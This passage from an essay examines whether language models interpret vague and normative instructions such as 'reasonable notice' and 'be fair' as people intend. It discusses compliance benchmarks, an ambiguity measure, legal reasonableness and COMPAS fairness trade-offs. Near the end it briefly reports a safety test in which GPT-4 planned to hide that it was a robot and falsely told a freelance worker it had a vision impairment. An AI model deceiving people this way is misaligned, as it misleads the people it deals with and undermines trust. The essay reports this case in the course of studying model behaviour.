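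Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, scored eight models on rules drawn from the specifications of OpenAI and Anthropic, financial regulations and other documents. The scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.88, where 1 means full compliance. When the researchers had two other models judge the same replies, one model's score varied by as much as 0.22, two thirds of the gap between the best and worst models, but the ranking stayed the same. Such scores may thus be fairly reliable for comparing models, but a claim that a model follows 80% of the rules depends heavily on the judge.

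*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Clifford and colleagues that different models agreed 73% of the time when applying the same set of principles, which researchers had derived from people's choices between replies. It is hard to tell how good or bad that is without knowing how often the models would agree by chance.

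### Misreading, not acting, and having no single reading

If a manager asks a model to raise the price of a $20 ticket "slightly" and it sets the price at $30, the model may have misread the word, or it may have understood that "slightly" means about a dollar and still set the wrong price. If the manager had asked for an "appropriate" price, there might have been no single correct reading, even for a careful assistant. These problems need different remedies, but the final price alone doesn't show which one occurred.

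To show that a model has misread a word, researchers have to know how people interpret it, as Patel and colleagues did for "reasonable" amounts. Most studies of instructions lack this comparison. Treating "drastically" as a rise of five points looks like a misreading, but Tabach has no human answers to confirm it. The study by He and colleagues asked people what rewritten rules meant, but not whether particular replies complied with them. If people had nearly all agreed about the soup recipe, some of the models would have been misreading the rule on equality, but if people had also been divided, the problem would have been the rule.

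If a model reads an instruction correctly but fails to follow it, its behaviour will conflict with its own interpretation. *SpecEval* (2025) comes closest to testing this, by having a developer's model judge whether replies from that developer's models meet the developer's specification. Pass rates differed between developers by nearly 20 percentage points. When a model judges that its own reply broke a rule, it probably understood the rule. But the judge saw examples of good and bad replies alongside the rule, and these may have given it information that it was not using when it wrote the reply.

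A high rate of rule-breaking isn't enough to show this failure. Rhodes and Singer report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, broke 70.7% of the strict requirements that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec, while two Claude models broke 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4o may have misread the requirements or failed to act on them. The judge was also a Claude model. Rhodes and Singer left out rules they could test only by asking for prohibited content. Models follow those rules most reliably, so the figures probably understate compliance.

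For rules with no single reading, Dong and colleagues offer a way to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. They ask each reader whether a rule permits a particular case and whether it prohibits it, and combine the answers into a score x. It is 1 if the reader thinks the rule permits the case, 0 if she thinks it prohibits it, and 0.5 if her answers don't settle the question. With n readers, an average score of x̄ and a variance of s² between readers, the disagreement is

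d = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄) = (4/n) · Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²

The first term on the right measures how undecided individual readers are, and the second measures how much they differ from one another. Suppose four of ten readers think that "minimize harm" permits the blunt opinion of the novel, four think it prohibits it, and two can't decide. The average is 0.5, so d is 1, the highest possible value. The two undecided readers account for 0.2 of this, and disagreement among the other eight accounts for 0.8. If all ten were undecided, d would also be 1, but all of it would come from the first term.

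The remedy may depend on whether individual uncertainty or disagreement between people is the larger term. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and Zhang in which extra context helped people who were individually uncertain, while discussion helped groups whose members disagreed. They also warn against simply asking a language model how ambiguous a rule is. In their test, a model's ratings missed texts that sounded decisive but led to conflicting verdicts, whereas comparing the verdicts of simulated readers identified them.

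Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that when a word has no single reading, a model will choose one interpretation and present the result as if it had made no choice. This could happen when a parent asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child or an employer asks for the most "qualified" applicant. The argument is conceptual, and no published study appears to have compared how models and people apply "appropriate", or even "brief", in a prompt. Researchers could easily test "brief" by counting the words in each reply and asking people which lengths they would accept.

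Developers can also leave fewer choices to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers behind Constitutional AI used a very general principle about what is good for humanity. They acknowledged that the AI system would have to interpret the principle, and that its interpretation would probably vary with language and culture. The paper proposes adding human decisions about particular cases, drawn from a range of cultures, much as court decisions clarify a vague statute. For "minimize harm", one such decision could be whether the model should have sent the blunt opinion of the novel.

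## Whether interpretation tests predict how normative instructions are followed

Normative instructions, such as "be fair" or "take reasonable care", depend on an evaluative word for their content. People give models such instructions because nobody can list in advance everything that fairness or care requires. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies on such words to describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules.

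If models do well on tests of interpretation, one might expect them to follow normative instructions as intended. That expectation rests on four premises:

1. Models read vague and evaluative words roughly as people do.
2. The reading a model gives in a test is the one it acts on.
3. The typical human reading is what the person giving the instruction means.
4. What holds for "strong" or "a reasonable number of weeks" also holds for "fair", "harmful" and "respectful".

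If all four premises are true, a model told to be fair will usually do what the person meant. But if each of the first three holds in 90% of cases and the failures are independent, all three hold together in only about 73% of cases (0.9³). The model will occasionally do the right thing by accident, for instance when it misreads a word the way an unusual speaker meant it. Even the 73% figure applies to "fair" only if premise 4 is true.

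### From a test answer to an action

The best reason to accept premise 1 is that models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. Some test results also support the premise. In the study by Patel and colleagues, for example, the models' typical "reasonable" amounts were fairly close to people's on most questions.

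However, the amount of agreement depends on whom researchers ask and how, and a model that usually agrees with people can still give a very different answer on a particular question. Someone who gives an instruction can't tell beforehand whether it will involve one of those questions. In the premise's defense, people misunderstand each other too, and many instructions leave room for error. A manager who asks for a "reasonable" delivery date may not mind whether it is in eight days or ten. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for everyday requests, but weaker where a wrong number would do serious damage.

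Premise 2 is uncertain, even though the same weights produce a model's answers and its actions. Those weights can produce different readings of a word when only the format of the question changes, and an instruction is another format. An instruction also usually comes with other goals. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an assistant to fill every shift and to give staff "reasonable notice" of changes. In a test, the assistant might answer that a week is reasonable. When a cook falls ill, it might still move someone to tomorrow's shift, because filling the gap has become more urgent. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

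Researchers could test premise 2 by having a model manage simulated schedules, recording how much notice it gives, and asking it in separate sessions how much is reasonable. The owner could also ask the assistant to state its reading before it starts, such as "at least seven days", and check the schedule against that. Mistakes would be easier to catch, but she would lose some of the flexibility that made "reasonable" useful.

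### When the speaker means something unusual

Premise 3 has good support in ordinary conversation. People choose words they expect others to understand in the usual way, so someone with an unusual standard has a reason to explain it. Courts often hold people to the usual understanding. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes a 1907 case in which an employee named Embry said he would quit unless his company renewed his contract. The company's president told him to "go ahead, you're all right", and the company later fired him. The president said he had never meant to renew the contract, but the court held the company to it because a reasonable person could have taken his words as a promise.

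The court's rule settles who bears the loss from a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that the listener understood what the speaker meant. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe a doctor who wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at 6 pm. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at 4 pm. The nurse gives the medication to Jane, at the wrong time. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instruction, but has not done what the doctor meant.

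The same thing can happen with "reasonable notice". Suppose most people consider a week's notice of a shift change reasonable, but the restaurant owner means two days, which she has always given and her staff have always accepted. An assistant that insists on a week follows the typical reading and leaves her short of staff whenever someone is ill.

A harder case is an owner who thinks two hours' notice is reasonable when her staff and nearly everyone else disagree. She may mean "give two hours' notice", or she may mean "give whatever notice is actually reasonable" and be wrong about how much that is. If she means the second, the assistant should give more notice than she would have given herself. She may never have considered which of the two she means. This problem hardly arises with "tall", because once people know the comparison class, there is little for the speaker to be wrong about.

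Anthropic explains its wording more carefully than most users explain theirs. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of correct values. It also wants Claude to recognize that the "deeper intention" behind Anthropic's more specific guidelines is for Claude to behave safely and ethically. A survey of which values the public considers good would therefore be a poor guide to what Anthropic means by "good values".

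One way to defend premise 3 is to weaken it. The typical reading may be the best guess when a listener knows nothing about the speaker, but a listener who knows more should use that knowledge or ask. The restaurant assistant, for example, could look at last year's schedules. Sometimes two readings are equally good, as in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case that Rane also discusses. The parties had agreed on a shipment of cotton aboard the *Peerless*, but there were two ships of that name, each party said he had meant a different one, and the court held the contract unenforceable. An assistant can ask which reading is meant before anything goes wrong.

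The weaker premise is much more plausible, but tests of typical readings provide little evidence for it. Researchers would have to test whether models adjust their readings to a particular speaker, and whether they ask when they don't know enough.

### A reasonable-person standard for AI

Rane begins by asking how society governs the human behaviour that models imitate. American courts often judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, and Rane argues that AI researchers should make this standard an explicit goal. Researchers have concentrated on intelligence, which in people is a different quality from reasonableness. They count a model's mistakes, but Rane thinks they should also ask what kind of mistakes the model makes, and whether a person could understand them, work around them and limit the damage.

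Rane thinks the standard is useful partly because it is flexible. Nobody could write rules for every situation, but judges and juries can draw on their experience. Few disputes reach court, which Rane takes as a sign that people mostly share an understanding of what is reasonable, though this is weak evidence because the cost of a lawsuit also deters people. Courts have sometimes resisted putting numbers on the idea. When a Nevada judge told jurors that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale from zero to ten, the state's supreme court reversed the decision and called the concept "inherently qualitative".

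The standard is also largely the same for everyone. Arbel traces the reasonable person to an 1837 case in which a man ignored his neighbour's warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. When it caught fire and burned the neighbour's property, the man argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen the danger, but the court ordered him to pay. Rane concludes that developers likewise can't excuse the harm a model does by pointing out that models often behave erratically. Developers who know about this behaviour can foresee the risk and should take precautions.

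Rane does not want to apply the reasonableness standard everywhere. A program that plays Go or predicts protein shapes is useful partly because it finds solutions that people wouldn't. For algorithms that police use, reasonableness should be only a minimum, and ordinary people should be able to challenge the result. What people consider reasonable also varies over time and between places. An American-built system for spotting poachers in African parks might not distinguish them from farmers protecting their livestock.

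Rane's standard would change the question in premise 3 from what the restaurant owner meant to how a reasonable listener would understand her. An assistant that knew nothing about her habits could then give a week's notice without being at fault. But Rane distinguishes the reasonable person from the average person, who may sometimes text while driving, so a model could match the average survey answer exactly and still not meet the standard. To test models against it, researchers would need a source of correct answers other than average survey answers, such as court decisions.

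A model also has to decide before it acts, often after hearing only one side, while a court decides afterwards, when both sides have presented their arguments. Rane does not claim that current models can do this. They may have the building blocks for a human-like understanding of reasonableness, but researchers won't know until they test for it.

### Whether following an instruction requires intentions

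A more radical objection is that models don't interpret words at all. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models lack these. In one of their examples, a babysitter says that five-year-old Malik, who is 130 cm, is "quite tall". He is tall for his age but short for a human being. Her remark is true only if she is comparing him with children of about his age, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye think depends on her intention. On their view, if a model writes the same sentence without such an intention, nothing determines what the sentence means.

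They extend the argument to all words, because even a word with one obvious meaning belongs to a particular language, and the speaker's intention determines which language she is speaking. Their reasons for denying that models have intentions concern how models work. A model receives text as numbered fragments, which often don't correspond to words, and learns to predict the next fragment. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the output seems meaningful because readers treat it as if a competent speaker had written it. They accept that people can learn true things this way. (They take the average height of five-year-old boys from ChatGPT.)

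When a model follows an instruction, however, it is the listener. The restaurant owner has intentions, so on this account her phrase "reasonable notice" has a meaning whoever or whatever receives it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make an exception for a model that is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt, so if a model's reply repeats her phrase, the standard for what is reasonable might still be hers.

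They also claim that models can't interpret other people's intentions, because models learn from text alone and have no information about the things words refer to. This claim is about the listener, but it doesn't follow from the claim about speakers and needs its own defence. Even if it is true, the assistant might reliably give the owner two days' notice, which is mainly what she needs, without understanding her in the philosophers' sense. Similarly, a test answer of "seven days" could help predict what a model will do even if the model means nothing by it. The objection therefore casts doubt on the word "read" in premise 1, but not on whether researchers can predict a model's behaviour.

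Whether a model has intentions behind its words matters more when the model instructs another program. If an assistant tells a second program to "treat the staff reasonably", and the owner never asked for this, the assistant is the speaker. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the assistant has no intention behind "reasonably" for the second program to work out.

Published replies mostly defend the view that what models write has meaning, with less discussion of how models interpret what others write. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's history connects it to the world. Someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because other people have used the name for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who calls a pet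 aardvark "Napoleon" lacks that intention, so they aren't referring to the emperor. The history of "tall" would also be less help, because people have used the word with many different comparison classes.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also argues that a model's output can be meaningful without intentions, because it depends on a language that people have already established, but leaves context-dependent words as an open problem. Theories that don't rely on the speaker's intentions often appeal to gestures, tone of voice or visible surroundings, and models have little access to these. The same limitation applies when a model interprets instructions, since an assistant that receives a typed instruction can't hear the owner's tone or see how busy the restaurant is.

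Stone and Stojnić reject the idea that intentions determine meaning, even for people. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the cat family but says "rats" by mistake has said something meaningful but false. They argue that rules of language also determine what pronouns refer to. One of their examples, from the linguist Andrew Kehler, is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker must mean Thatcher, yet people hear a mistake, as if "her" referred to Reagan. Stone and Stojnić take this as evidence of a rule that the speaker's intention can't override.

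They have argued elsewhere that conventional rules also govern how speakers negotiate standards for vague words, but they say such proposals need more support before anyone applies them to chatbots. A rule about pronouns is very different from a rule that determines how much notice is reasonable.

Other replies question the claim that models lack intentions. The anotherpanacea blog post *Denotation Without Answerability* points out that a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. GPT-4's reasoning text included a plan to hide that it was a robot, and it then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The paper suggests that models may have something like communicative intentions in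 a limited sense, at least while pursuing a goal that a person has given them.

### When people agree on the facts but not on what is fair

How people use "reasonable" gives some support to premise 4. The amounts people consider reasonable partly reflect their ideals, so a model that gives similar amounts may have learned something about what people approve of. "Fair" also has many clear cases. For example, hardly anyone would think it fair for a teacher to lower a pupil's grade because she dislikes his brother.

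But people who disagree about fairness may not even agree on what to measure, whereas a delay can be measured in weeks. One example is COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true, as these invented numbers show.

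| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high-risk who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that prove correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 20% | 5% |

Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the program is fair. One thinks it is, because a high-risk rating is equally reliable for both groups. The other objects that, among people who will not reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in Group B.

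A somewhat more accurate program would not necessarily resolve this. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and r the share of reoffenders whom the program rates high-risk. The share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk is then

f = r · p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v

If r and v are the same for both groups but p differs, f must differ too, unless every high-risk rating is correct or the program never rates a reoffender high-risk.

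*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that many formal definitions of fairness conflict in realistic situations, and that people generally don't agree on fairness in algorithms. Their views seem to depend heavily on whether the outcome favours them. There may therefore be no typical human reading of "be fair" for a model to match, and the person who gave that instruction may not have realized that it could be read in more than one way.

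*Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics* (2021) argues that in the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, Northpointe's approach reflects fairness, while ProPublica's objection appeals to a different value, solidarity. If so, a model could ask which of the two the user wants, but a user who wants both would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) lists other ideas that "fairness" can express, including consistency, impartiality and honesty, and notes that the word is notoriously hard to translate.

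A defender of premise 4 might reply that people don't need to share one reading if a model can find terms they could all accept. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with principles that people mutually agree on despite their different values. The paper acknowledges that they may fail to agree, and treats this as more dangerous when a system places substantial burdens on others. If two flatmates can't agree on a fair way to divide the chores, an assistant can leave the matter to them with little harm. With a risk score, the defendant bears the consequences of whichever definition the court adopts.

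Premise 4 is therefore safer to assume for some uses of "fair" than for others. A program would be unfair by both standards if its high-risk ratings were less reliable for one group and it also wrongly gave them to more of that group's non-reoffenders. Researchers could first compare models with people on cases like this. They could then check, in cases where the standards conflict, such as the one in the table, whether a model tells the user about the conflict or applies one standard without mentioning it. The same approach would work for "harmful" and "respectful".
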